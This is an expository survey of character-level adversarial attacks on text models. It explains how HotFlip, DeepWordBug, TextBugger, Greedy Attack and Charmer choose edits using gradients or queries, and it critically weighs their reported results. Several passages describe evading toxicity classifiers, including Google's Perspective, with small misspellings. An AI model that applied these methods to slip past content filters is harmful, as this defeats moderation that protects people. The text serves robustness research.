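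- The divergence between the two distributions compares all the probabilities before and after the edit. A common version is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_c p(c) \ln \frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$, where $p(c)$ and $q(c)$ are the probabilities of character $c$ after the clean and the edited text. It needs no known continuation, but it is also large for justified changes such as the one between "the ca" and "the co".

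Applied to the change from "acc" to "bcc" in the small network, with "x" as the true continuation, they give these results.

| Measure | $w = 2$ | $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Top character | changes from x to y | stays x |
| Loss on "x" | 0.02 to 2.24 | 0.24 to 0.40 |
| Divergence | 2.12 | 0.03 |

Some applications need a measure based on rank. People who cannot use a keyboard may type through a brain-computer interface, which often offers letters one after another and detects the wanted one from brain signals. Liu and Smith (2023), in *Adapting Transformer Language Models for Predictive Typing in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, therefore score a model by one divided by the rank of the correct letter. If an edit moves that letter from first to fourth place, the score falls from 1 to 0.25 and the user waits longer. In Dasher, a program described in *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based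 Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025), the probabilities themselves matter, because the user steers a cursor through boxes of letters and likelier letters get larger boxes.

A small rise in loss is not always a fault, even when the edited text is still readable. Real texts with one typo often contain more, so further mistakes are more likely after "Washingtpn". The model should therefore lower the probability it assigns to "C", but only slightly.

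### Evidence from related models

A literature search found no published study devoted to attacking next-character prediction with small, readable edits. The evidence comes from related experiments that each lack some part of that attack.

The closest experiment to a test of how one letter changes a recurrent model's next prediction is in *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018). They trained a two-layer character-level LSTM on Shakespeare and had it continue a given opening text. Their program tried to make the network write any of ten forbidden words by randomly substituting, inserting or deleting characters in the opening. It kept a new version for further editing if that version put the network into a hidden state unlike any seen before. In 24 hours, the network wrote six of the ten words, compared with one under purely random editing.

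The result suggests that new hidden states are a useful guide to new behaviour. It provides little evidence about the effect of changing a single letter, because the edits could accumulate and the opening did not have to stay readable. The network also took its own output as input, so one changed character could alter everything after it. Odena and Goodfellow report only one run of each method, so the difference between six and one is somewhat uncertain.

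Guo and colleagues changed one word per input to attack an LSTM that predicts the next word. Their method uses gradients to push the hidden state away from the value that the previous state and the cell state would normally produce. It raised the network's perplexity, which is $e$ to the power of the average loss, from 150 to 285, while a random replacement word raised it to 230. In terms of loss, the random replacement caused about two-thirds as large an increase as the attack. Some of the increase may be justified, because replacing "Monday" with a dollar sign, as in one of their examples, changes what should come next.

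Hahn and colleagues, who used an LSTM as a model of human reading, measured losses in a way that helps separate the loss on an odd letter from its effect on later text. They added up the network's losses over the letters of each word. They estimated that a misspelling raised the total for the word itself by 13.9. Increasing the share of misspelt words in the text from 10% to 50% raised the total for words in general, correct or not, by only 1.6. Most of the extra loss fell on the unusual letters, and comparatively little carried over to the words that followed. However, these were random swaps and common misspellings, and an attacker would choose edits for their effect on what follows.

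Liu and Smith tested how well four transformers, a newer type of network than the LSTM, predicted the next character after replacing part of the preceding text with random letters. Some of the models that did best on clean text became much worse. In *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025), a model that combines character-level and word-level processing correctly completed "Unce upon a ti" with "me, there was". A token-based comparison model wrote "ime, there was", repeating the "i".

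*Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) tested models that read text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters. It used HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four endings, and altered the text in five ways, such as deleting or repeating characters. Averaged over clean and altered text, the best model scored 29.0% and an ordinary transformer 27.7%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so these results can't show much about robustness.

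*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) attacks next-token prediction directly, but mainly by adding numbers to the model's internal vectors, which no one could do by typing.

### Why a misspelt word can end up near the wrong words

In the network that HotFlip attacks, changing one letter changes the vector for the whole word before the recurrent part processes it. Each filter spans six characters and can cover a short word entirely, so one substitution can change the output of every filter.

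To show the effect, Ebrahimi and colleagues took the vectors of eight edited words and looked up the known words with the most similar vectors.

| Original | Edited | Nearest known words |
|---|---|---|
| past | pas!t | pasturing, pasture, pastor, Task |
| Alps | llps | lips, laps, legs, slips |
| talk | taln | tall, tale, tales, talent |
| local | loral | moral, Moral, coral, morals |
| you | yoTu | Tutu, Hutu, Turku, Futurum |
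| ships | hips | dips, hops, lips, hits |
| actor | actr | act, acting, actress, acts |
| lowered | owered | powered, empowered, owed, overpowered |

Most of the neighbours are spelled like the edited string but have little to do with the original word's meaning. "Actr" is an exception, since its neighbours "acting" and "actress" would probably lead a news classifier to the same topic as "actor".

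Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this effect to how densely word vectors fill the space. The network has a vector for every possible string, instead of one placeholder for all unknown words, so a small edit can easily move a word into another word's neighbourhood.

The table illustrates this explanation but does not show how common the problem is. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose the eight words because the original was no longer among the five nearest after the edit, and they do not report how often that happens. The fault requires both a dense space and a one-letter change that moves the vector a long way compared with the distance between words. If the network had learned to ignore such changes, it could place "llps" right next to "Alps" even in a dense space.

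A related measurement supports the part of the explanation about the placeholder. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) tested programs that try to recognise misspelt words before a classifier reads the text. It misspelt one word per sentence in every way an attack allowed and counted how many different results reached the classifier. Among word-level programs, those that left unknown words unchanged gave the attacker fewer different results, because all unknown strings then looked the same to the classifier.

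That protection has a drawback, because the model learns nothing from the letters of an unknown word. A word-level network tested by Hahn and colleagues assigned higher probabilities to misspelt words than to correct ones. Even in error-free text, 17% of the words were outside its vocabulary, so it had learned to predict the placeholder often.

### Whether chance correlations explain the errors

Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in the training data. In any finite collection of film reviews, some neutral words will by chance occur more often in positive reviews than in negative ones. Suppose this happens to "definitely" but not to "certainly". A classifier that learns this chance pattern will associate "definitely" with positive reviews, so an attacker can replace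 "certainly" with "definitely" to shift the output without changing the meaning.

Their mathematical version has two classes and $V$ neutral tokens, each with the same true probability, at most $p$, in both classes. A token is spurious if the logarithm of the ratio between its observed frequencies in the two classes exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. In a training set of size $D$, this logarithm varies around 0 approximately as a normal distribution, with a variance of at least

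$$\sigma^2(p) = \frac{1}{D}\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)$$

The expected number of spurious tokens is therefore at least $V\,(1 - \Phi(\gamma/\sigma(p)))$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The number grows as the vocabulary gets larger and its words rarer, and falls with more training data.

To show that spurious tokens lead to successful attacks, Kuleshov and colleagues assume that each such token raises the model's score for the wrong class by at least $\gamma$. This is true by construction for Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up one weight per token, but it isn't guaranteed for neural networks.

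The theory does not apply to individual letters, because an alphabet is a very small vocabulary. Suppose the training text has 10 million characters, all 27 symbols (26 letters and the space) are equally common, and a token is spurious if it occurs more than twice as often in one class as in the other. Then $\gamma$ is 0.69, $\sigma$ is 0.0016, and the expected number of spurious letters is practically zero.

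The formula might also apply to combinations of letters. Under the same assumptions, it gives about 700 spurious strings among the 531,441 possible strings of four symbols. This estimate is low, because the variance in the proof is four times as large for classes of equal size, which would give about 35,000. A single substitution inside a text changes four overlapping strings. The 1,560 possible substitutions in a 60-character text create almost 6,000 new strings, of which about eight would be spurious even on the low estimate.

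This calculation fits real text poorly, because common strings occur too often to correlate with a label by chance, and most other strings hardly occur at all. An edit such as "mooP" produces strings that may never have appeared in the training text. Strings absent from that text can't have a chance correlation with any label, so the network's response to them depends on other strings it has learned.

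Kuleshov and colleagues used an even smaller alphabet, the four letters of DNA. They trained classifiers to distinguish protein-coding stretches of mouse DNA from copies in which they had randomly changed half the letters. Groups of three letters, called codons, specify the parts of a protein. Several codons can specify the same part, so an attacker can swap one for another without changing the protein. Changing 9–10% of the letters in this way lowered an LSTM's accuracy from 94.6% to 8.9%.

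The result shows that a small alphabet does not protect a model, but the cause is probably a real difference in codon frequencies rather than chance. Genes generally use some equivalent codons more than others, and randomly changing half the letters weakens that preference. With only 64 codons and 100,000 training sequences, accidental differences in frequency should be tiny. Naive Bayes, which relies entirely on the frequencies of individual tokens, classified 88.5% of the unaltered test sequences correctly, which would be impossible if the differences were accidents of the training set. Kuleshov and colleagues note that equivalent tokens can differ for real reasons as well as by chance.

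Their results on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses provide another check on whether accidents in the training data caused most of the errors. If they did, different models trained on the same reviews should fail on the same edited texts. Word replacements chosen to mislead an LSTM lowered its accuracy from 94.7% to 33.2%, but lowered a character-level convolutional network's accuracy only from 94.9% to 91.0%. Replacements chosen for the convolutional network lowered its own accuracy to 49.8% and the LSTM's to 88.5%. Most of the damage therefore seems to depend on how the particular network responds to its input, although two networks may pick up different accidents from the same data.

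To apply to next-character prediction, the theory would have to treat the next character as the label and the preceding string as the token. There are so many long strings that most occur only a few times in training, and a string that occurred three times may have been followed by "e" each time by chance. If a network memorised such coincidences, an edit that produced one of these strings could lead to a confident wrong prediction. Kuleshov and colleagues tested only classifiers, so their experiments do not test this version of the theory.

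## Choosing the edit with the model's gradients

The first gradient attacks on recurrent text models changed whole words. Papernot and colleagues faced two difficulties when they built one in 2016. The chain rule gives the derivative of a long calculation from the derivatives of its steps, but it does not apply directly to a recurrent network, which feeds its state back into itself in a loop. The input is also made of words, and an attacker can replace a word but cannot change it by a small amount.

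A recurrent network that reads 71 words performs the same calculation 71 times, so it is equivalent to a chain of 71 identical copies with no loop, each taking its old state from the copy before. Researchers call this unfolding. In the unfolded network, the derivative of the output with respect to an early word contains the product of the Jacobians of all the steps in between.

For the second difficulty, Papernot and colleagues used only the signs of the derivatives. Their LSTM had a dictionary of 10,000 words, each with an embedding of 128 numbers. The signs showed which of these numbers to raise or lower to weaken the current class. The program took a word from the review and searched the dictionary for the replacement whose embedding came closest to making these changes. It repeated this with other words until the class changed. In one review, "I wouldn't rent this one" became "Excellent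 wouldn't rent this one", which is ungrammatical but still negative. The average of about nine replacements per review comes only from training reviews, all of which the network classified correctly. The network classified only 78% of new reviews correctly, so the attack might have needed fewer replacements on those.

In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) attacked a character-level convolutional network that sorts short encyclopedia descriptions into 14 classes. They first applied the fast gradient sign method to the one-hot vectors. This changed the class of a text about a Suzuki motorcycle, but the new text began "bgaaeaTheaSuzukicDR-Z400aisa". They then used the gradient to find the words that mattered most to the classifier. Their program marked the 50 characters with the largest gradient entries in each text and treated words with at least three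 of them as important. A person then chose the edits, using the important words in the attacked text to decide where to edit and important words that were frequent in another class's training texts to decide what to insert. The edits included common misspellings, look-alike characters and inserted phrases, and took about 15 minutes per text.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether readers notice such edits by asking 23 students to mark any passages that looked altered. The students marked 240 places, but only 12 of those places matched any of the 594 changes they had been shown. But many of the changes were inserted phrases or invented facts, so the result is weak evidence about whether readers notice typos.

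### Scoring every substitution at once

HotFlip uses the gradient to choose the new letter as well as the position. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ lowers one entry of the one-hot vector from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. If the loss $J$ changed at a constant rate along the way, it would rise by

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

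where $x^{(a)}$ and $x^{(b)}$ are the entries for the two characters at that position. The derivative for $b$ exists even though $b$ is not in the text, because the network's equations accept any number in that entry, not just 0 or 1.

Suppose again that the alphabet is h, e, l and o, and that the gradient at an "h" is (−0.2, 0.5, 0.1, −0.3). The estimate for "e" is 0.5 − (−0.2) = 0.7, for "l" it is 0.3, and for "o" it is −0.1. An attacker would choose "e", and would expect "o" to help the model slightly.

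A forward pass runs the model on the text and computes the loss. A backward pass computes the derivatives of the loss for every character at every position. These derivatives estimate how much each possible substitution would change the loss, and the attacker picks the substitution with the largest estimate. For the 60-character text with 27 symbols, the two passes replace 1,560 separate runs of the model.

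If the network uses embeddings, the same estimate is $(E_b - E_a) \cdot \nabla_e J$, where $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the embeddings of the two characters and $\nabla_e J$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies this version to tokens defensively, to find replacements that make a model's output less useful for training another model.

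### How accurate the estimates are

Such an estimate can be far from the true effect, even in the network with a single number as its state. With $w = 2$ and the input "acc", the network gives the correct output "x" a probability of 0.984. The derivative of the loss with respect to the input $u$ is −0.0657 at the first letter, −0.0359 at the second and −0.0247 at the third. Changing the first "a" to "b" lowers $u$ from 0.3 to −0.3, so the estimated rise in the loss is −0.6 × −0.0657 = 0.039. The table lists all six possible substitutions.

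| Substitution | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| First letter to b | 0.039 | 2.22 |
| First letter to c | 0.020 | 0.30 |
| Second letter to b | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| Third letter to b | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Third letter to a | −0.007 | −0.005 |
| Second letter to a | −0.011 | −0.006 |

The estimates rank the edits correctly, but their sizes are wrong, and the estimate for the best edit is 56 times too small. Most of this error arises at the end of the calculation, where the network computes the probability from the score $4h + 1$. When the model is already confident, a small change in this score barely changes the loss. The error is much smaller for the score itself, with a predicted fall of 2.5 and a true fall of 6.3. Papernot and colleagues took their derivatives from the scores instead of the probabilities because they found the calculation more stable.

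The derivatives Liang and colleagues published for one of their edits show the same pattern in a real network. Misspelling "film" as "flim" changed the output from 99.6% Film to 99.0% Company. Adding up the derivatives for the two letters gives an estimated rise of 0.07 in the loss on Film, but the true rise was at least 4.6. The derivatives of the loss on Company are about 240 times as large, with the opposite signs, and give an estimated fall of 17.5. If Company held most of the remaining 0.4% at the start, its loss was only about 5.5 and could not have fallen that far. The two sets of derivatives are almost proportional, so an attacker could have used either to judge this edit.

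The gradient can also rank the edits wrongly. Suppose the small network reads an "a" followed by seven "c"s. By the gradient's estimate, changing the last letter to "b" raises the loss by 0.0008 and changing the first raises it by 0.000006. The true rises are 0.001 for the last letter and 2.88 for the first, which lowers the probability of "x" from 0.992 to 0.056. A gradient attack would therefore overlook the first letter, the only one that matters. The estimate is wrong because the gradient measures only the effect of small shifts, and a small shift in the first state fades as the network reads the "c"s. The actual substitution is large enough to push the state below zero, and from there it settles at the opposite extreme.

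In the main test on real text, from their translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues substituted one character in every word of the German test set, each time choosing the substitution with the largest estimated rise in loss. They then compared the sum of the estimates for each sentence with the true rise. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the sentences identically. The estimates also varied less than the true rises. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that the gradient is good enough for ranking edits.

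This is weaker support than it seems, because the experiment ranked whole sentences, each with many edits, while an attacker has to rank competing edits within one sentence. Both sums probably also grow with the number of words, so they would correlate somewhat even if the estimates for single edits were poor.

Ebrahimi and colleagues give a more direct comparison on the conference poster for HotFlip. The gradient-based search needed one more substitution on average to mislead the classifier, apparently compared with a search that computes the exact loss for each edit. If so, the errors in the ranking weaken the attack only slightly.

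### Insertions, deletions and several edits

The formula covers only substitutions, so HotFlip treats other edits as sequences of substitutions. Each word has a fixed number of character positions in the network's input, and a padding symbol fills the unused ones. HotFlip turns "past" into "pas!t" by changing "t" to "!" and the padding after it to "t". It turns "actor" into "actr" by changing "o" to "r" and the final "r" to padding. Swapping two neighbouring letters always takes two substitutions.

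The estimate for a chain of substitutions is the sum of the estimates for each one. Because longer chains have more terms, Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the sum by $\sqrt{2N}$, the Euclidean length of a change with $N$ substitutions. In the translation study, they found that this scaling made little difference. An insertion near the start of a long word shifts nearly all of its letters, and the estimate is probably less reliable for such a large change to the input.

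The simplest way to choose several edits is greedy search. The attacker makes the edit with the highest estimate, computes a new gradient for the edited text, and repeats until the model makes a mistake or the budget runs out. Beam search keeps the $b$ most promising edited texts at each step instead of one, so it can find a good pair of edits even when neither has the highest estimate on its own.

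With a budget of $r$ edits and a beam of width $b$, beam search needs on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Computing the exact loss for every substitution would take on the order of $brL|V|$ forward passes, where $L$ is the length of the text and $|V|$ is the size of the alphabet. For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70, a budget of 20 edits and a beam of 10, the exact search would need about 2.8 million forward passes, compared with about 200 forward and 200 backward passes for beam search with gradients.

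HotFlip originally ranked the texts in the beam by adding up the estimates for all their edits. This can greatly underestimate an edit's effect. In the small network, it would count the change from "acc" to "bcc" as an increase of 0.039, when the loss actually rose by 2.22. In the translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues got better results by adding the estimate for the next edit to the current text's true loss, which the forward pass has already computed.

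### The attack on news items

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG's News, which has 120,000 news items for training and 7,600 for testing, split equally among the four topics. The classifier's convolutional network over letters feeds two stacked LSTM layers with 500 units each, and a final layer turns the last hidden state into a probability for each topic. The attacker used a beam width of 10 and could change at most 10% of an item's characters.

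Beam search achieved the success rate of more than 90% at a confidence of 0.9. Greedy search did worse, especially when the attack had to produce high-confidence errors. A black-box attacker that made random substitutions and checked their effect succeeded less often than either.

At a confidence of 0.5, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of characters, or about eight in a 200-character item. Ebrahimi and colleagues do not report how many items the network misclassified after a single-letter change. The high success rate shows that a few well-chosen edits can make the network misclassify most items, which is a weaker claim than saying one edit can.

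### Choosing what the model should get wrong

The formula works with any loss that has a gradient, so an attacker can target a particular error by changing the loss. The translation study compares three goals. An untargeted attack raises the loss on the whole correct translation. To remove one word, the attacker raises the loss on that word alone. To force a chosen word into the translation, the attacker lowers the loss on that new word. In an earlier, related small experiment with sequences of numbers, Papernot and colleagues changed selected steps of the output by altering inputs that strongly affected those steps but had little effect on the others.

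Ebrahimi and colleagues trained models to translate French, German and Czech subtitles of TED talks into English, and tested them on about 1,100 sentences per language. Their untargeted attack edited every word once, using a single gradient for the whole sentence. The table gives the resulting BLEU scores, where lower means more damage, with gradient-chosen edits before the slash and random edits after it. On clean text, the same models scored 37.5, 31.8 and 26.4, though with a somewhat more thorough translation method.

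| Edit made in every word | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 4.27 / 6.98 | 4.50 / 6.87 | 4.31 / 6.09 |
| Insertion | 4.74 / 4.85 | 3.91 / 4.31 | 4.66 / 5.86 |
| Deletion | 4.99 / 5.86 | 5.63 / 5.73 | 6.30 / 6.62 |
| Exchange of neighbours | 4.87 / 5.20 | 4.94 / 4.74 | 6.05 / 5.82 |

Random edits did nearly as much damage as edits chosen with the gradient, and random exchanges did slightly more in German and Czech. The gradient helped most with substitutions, where the attacker has a whole alphabet to choose from. But a misspelling in every word ruins so much of the translation that a better attack can do little further damage. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that untargeted attacks are a poor way to compare attackers on such a fragile system.

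Removing a particular word is a better test. The attacker used greedy search and could change up to 20% of the sentence's characters. Let $T$ be the original translation, $T_p$ the same translation with only the unwanted word replaced by a placeholder, and $T_{adv}$ the translation after the attack. The attack succeeds if

$$\frac{\mathrm{BLEU}(T, T_{adv})}{\mathrm{BLEU}(T, T_p)} \ge \alpha$$

A higher $\alpha$ demands that more of the translation survive. Gradient attacks succeeded much more often than random ones, and they needed fewer edits when they did remove the word:

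| Source language | Characters changed with gradients | Characters changed at random |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 |

These averages include every case in which the word disappeared, even if the rest of the translation got worse. In one German sentence, changing "verdammt" to "öberdammt" removed the word "damn" from the translation, but also replaced the end of the sentence with "so much of all that need to be". The translation's BLEU ratio was 0.52, so a strict $\alpha$ would count the attack as a failure. The gradient attack ran the model about a quarter as many times for French and German and a fifth as many for Czech, but the backward passes and the sorting of estimates made the two attacks take about the same time.

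Forcing a chosen word into the translation is much harder than removing one, because translation models select from tens of thousands of words. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore started with the word that the model had ranked second most likely at that point. This easier attack still succeeded far less often than removal, though choosing edits with gradients worked more often than choosing them at random. For the hundredth most likely word, the success rate was less than a tenth of the rate for the second most likely.

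The harder goals also require edits that people may not be able to read. To replace "feminist" with "ruin", the attacker changed "Feministin" to "FbeminisMin", which a German reader could probably still recognize. To replace "competition" with "throwaway", it changed "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt". The edit budget applied to the whole sentence, so the attacker could use all of it on one word. The second edit counts as a success although it is unreadable, so success rates for distant target words probably overstate what an attacker could achieve with readable text.

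### Training a network to imitate HotFlip

HotFlip begins each attack from scratch. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) trained a second network to predict HotFlip's edits, so that the attacker no longer needed gradients or a search. They trained a character-level classifier to recognize toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions, then ran HotFlip on each of 13,815 toxic comments until the classifier gave "toxic" a probability below 0.15. Each step became a training example for the second network, with the current text as input and the position and new letter as output. This network, DistFlip, is an LSTM that reads the comment in both directions.

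They also built HotFlip+, a slower version of HotFlip, because the gradient estimate is not always right. HotFlip+ uses the estimates to discard unpromising substitutions, then runs the classifier on many of the others to find their true effect. The table gives the average number of substitutions needed to change the classifier's decision. The third column excludes about 15% of comments, which consisted mostly of repeated profanities and needed many edits. The last column gives the time per attack relative to the version of DistFlip that learned from HotFlip+.

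| Attack | Edits, all comments | Edits, without repeated profanities | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random position and letter | 56.0 | 24.57 | not reported |
| HotFlip, greedy | 13.8 | 2.24 | 16.7 |
| HotFlip, beam of 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 19.4 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 38.6 |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 | 108 |
| DistFlip | 5.05 | 1.88 | 1 |

Gradients matter far more in attacks on toxic-comment classifiers than in the untargeted attack on translators. On most comments, greedy HotFlip needed about two edits, while random substitution needed about 25. A wider beam hardly helped, and checking the gradient-based estimates reduced the count by another half an edit. Toxic comments may be unusually easy to attack because the classifier's decision often depends on one or two offensive words.

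DistFlip was 19 to 39 times as fast as HotFlip with beam search and needed a similar number of edits. This comparison excludes the time HotFlip+ took to produce DistFlip's training examples, so DistFlip saves time overall only when attacking many texts.

An attacker can also use DistFlip on a classifier whose parameters are secret. Gil and colleagues took 136 toxic comments, edited them until their own classifier no longer rated them as toxic, and submitted them to Google's Perspective. The average toxicity score fell from 0.9 to 0.67 after five edits per comment. In 42% of cases, the score fell below the toxic range, though some of these comments were still rated "uncertain". Changing "die" to "dke" in one comment lowered its score from 0.82 to 0.32. The edits affected people's ratings much less. In a separate test, annotators rated 87.6% of the attacked comments as toxic, compared with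 89.8% of unaltered toxic comments.

### Gradients in models that read tokens

HotFlip's formula is still used, but mostly to replace whole tokens. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) describes the formula's role in Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a 2023 method for optimizing prompts. This method uses the formula's estimates to select a set of promising tokens, draws replacements from the set at random, and runs the model on each candidate to find the best. Like HotFlip+, it uses the gradient only to narrow the search. ADAPT looks for texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a language model. When it uses gradients, it draws from the 512 tokens with the best estimates, but it makes about half of its replacements without them.

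Token-based models pose a more basic problem for character-level attacks. They look up one embedding for a whole word or piece of a word, so the input has no entry for a single letter, and an attacker can't compute a derivative for one. Changing a letter may also change how the word is split. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "boston", which is one token for BERT, a widely used language model, while "bosfon" is three. Its solution is to split the word into pieces before the attack, then use gradients to replace the middle pieces with others of similar length and appearance, so that the result looks like a spelling change. Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2024) instead choose edits by querying the model. They cite the difficulty of using gradients as one reason researchers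 had paid less attention to character-level attacks than to token-level ones.

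## Choosing the edit by querying the model

An attacker without gradients can run the model on an altered text and see how the output changes. Trying every possible edit this way takes thousands of runs for one change and far too many for several. Query attacks therefore first alter each position in some standard way to see how much it affects the output, then try replacements at the positions that affect it most.

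Querying works on token-based models as well as character-level ones, because the attacker doesn't need a derivative with respect to each letter. But the attacks described here need the model's scores. If a model returns only the predicted class, the attacker can't see the effect of most small edits.

### Finding the important words and misspelling them

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) introduced an attack called DeepWordBug in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. It can score a word in four ways. For "favorite" in the sentence "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", they are:

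- The Replace-1 score is the fall in the model's output when the placeholder for unknown words takes the place of "favorite".
- The temporal head score is the difference between the outputs for "This is definitely my favorite" and "This is definitely my".
- The temporal tail score is the difference between the outputs for "favorite restaurant" and "restaurant".
- The combined score adds the head score to a weighted tail score.

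DeepWordBug then misspells the highest-scoring words until it has used up its edit budget. It substitutes, inserts or deletes a letter at random, or swaps two adjacent letters. It never checks whether a misspelling helped, so the number of queries grows only with the number of words. Against a character-level model, the attack scores single characters and replaces the most important ones with random characters.

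Gao and colleagues attacked a word-level LSTM and a character-level convolutional network on eight datasets of news, reviews, encyclopedia entries, questions and emails, with up to 30 edits per text. They report that accuracy fell by an average of 68% of its original value for the LSTM and 48% for the convolutional network. In percentage points, the average falls are about 58 and 39. On AG's News, for instance, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 21.3%, a fall of 69 percentage points, or 76% of the original value. The 68% and 48% figures also come from different scores, as the table of average relative falls shows.

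| How the attack chose positions | Word-level LSTM | Character-level convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| Largest gradient | 16.5% | 22.1% |
| Temporal head score | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Temporal tail score | 68.1% | 31.8% |
| Combined score | 64.4% | 30.4% |
| Replace-1 score | 63.0% | 48.6% |

The choice of position clearly matters, but the gradient row is not a fair test of an attack like HotFlip. It used the gradient only to pick positions and then put random letters there, while HotFlip also uses it to pick the letter. (One of the gradient figures for the LSTM on AG's News is also wrong, since the accuracy and the percentage fall contradict each other. If the accuracy is right, the average is 21%.)

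The LSTM results are weak evidence about the effect of particular letters, because almost any misspelling turns a word into the same placeholder. Gao and colleagues found that the type of edit made little difference, except that swaps use up the edit budget twice as fast. Thirty edits are also a lot for AG's News, where the average item has about 41 words, so putting each edit in a different word would misspell nearly three-quarters of them. Surprisingly, 30 random edits lowered the LSTM's accuracy on these items by only about one point, so the random baseline may have been weaker than its description suggests.

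*TextBugger* (2018) also looks for important words but chooses its edits more carefully. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, it tries a random sample of typos and keeps the best. The version in TextAttack, an open-source collection of attacks, can delete or insert a character, swap neighbouring characters, use a look-alike character, or replace the whole word with one that has a similar embedding. TextBugger is therefore only partly a character-level attack. In one film review, for example, it changed "bleak" to "somber".

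The attacks in *TextBugger* misled commercial text-analysis services from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon, whose parameters were secret. The paper reports that readers correctly recognised 94.9% of the attacked texts. The providers have had years to change these services, so the result mainly shows that the method worked without knowledge of the models' internals.

### Trying every letter at the chosen positions

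Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, replaced the random misspelling with a search. Greedy Attack blanks out each character in turn and records how likely the model's original answer is to change. It selects the $k$ most important positions, then tries every character of the alphabet at each one in turn and keeps the most damaging.

Making $k$ edits this way to a text of $d$ characters, with an alphabet of $m$ characters, takes about $d + km$ queries. With 200 characters, an alphabet of 69 and five edits, that is 200 + 5 × 69 = 545 queries, each taking about as much compute as one forward pass.

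On AG's News, five edits reduced the accuracy of a character-level convolutional network to that of random guessing, about 25% with four topics. "Accuracy" here means the share of texts for which the network gave the same answer before and after the attack, whether or not that answer was right, so five edits changed roughly three answers in four.

Not all of these edits are readable. To move an item from Business to World, the attack changed "Sirius" to "Skrius", "Shock" to "Shopk" and "satellite" to "satihlhte". In another item, it used four of its five edits to turn what was presumably "web site" into "y)c tite". The search doesn't prevent most of the edits from falling in one word.

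Gumbel Attack avoids queries during the attack by training two networks in advance, one to choose positions and one to choose replacements. Training runs into the familiar problem that a choice among positions is discrete and has no useful gradient. The solution is to replace the choice with a set of weights

$$C_i = \frac{\exp((\ln p_i + \varepsilon_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\ln p_j + \varepsilon_j)/\tau)}$$

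where $p_i$ is the probability of choosing position $i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the weights approach a one-hot vector that selects position $i$ with probability $p_i$. For larger values they are a smooth mixture, so training can pass gradients through them. Yang and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.5. They class Gumbel Attack as black-box, although its training requires a model with usable derivatives.

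Gumbel Attack was the fastest of the methods compared, even with its training time included, but on AG's News it was less effective than Greedy Attack. It was also less effective than blanking out the most important characters, which suggests that much of an attack's effect comes from choosing the right positions. People correctly classified 91.2% of a sample of 200 successfully attacked news items with ten edits each, compared with 93.3% before the edits.

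### How Charmer searches

Greedy Attack cannot insert or delete characters, and it chooses all its positions before making the first edit. Charmer, the attack that Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes both limits. Each round makes one edit:

1. Place an empty slot before, between and after all the characters. A text of $|S|$ characters then has $2|S| + 1$ positions.
2. Put a space at each position in turn and compute the loss. Where the text already has a space, remove it instead.
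3. Keep the 20 positions where this test gave the highest loss.
4. At each of those positions, try every character of the alphabet and also the empty slot.
5. Keep the version with the highest loss. Stop if the model now gives a wrong class, and otherwise start the next round from this version.

The slots let one operation represent every kind of edit. Filling an empty slot is an insertion, replacing one character with another is a substitution, and emptying a filled slot is a deletion. The loss is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so it reaches 0 when the model's prediction is about to change.

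One of Charmer's published examples shows what a round costs. The text is "unflinchingly bleak and desperate", from SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews that are labelled positive or negative. It has 33 characters, including spaces, and therefore 67 positions. Three of the 67 tests are:

| Position | Text with the test edit | Type of edit |
|---|---|---|
| Slot between "l" and "e" | unflinchingly bl eak and desperate | insertion |
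| "l" in "bleak" | unflinchingly b eak and desperate | substitution |
| Space before "bleak" | unflinchinglybleak and desperate | deletion |

The SST-2 test sentences contain 55 different characters. Trying each of them and the empty slot at 20 positions takes 20 × 56 = 1,120 queries, which brings the round's total to 1,187. A few of these queries change nothing because they put an empty slot into an empty slot. The chosen edit turned "bleak" into "ableak". BERT then classified the text as positive instead of negative, and the attack stopped after one round.

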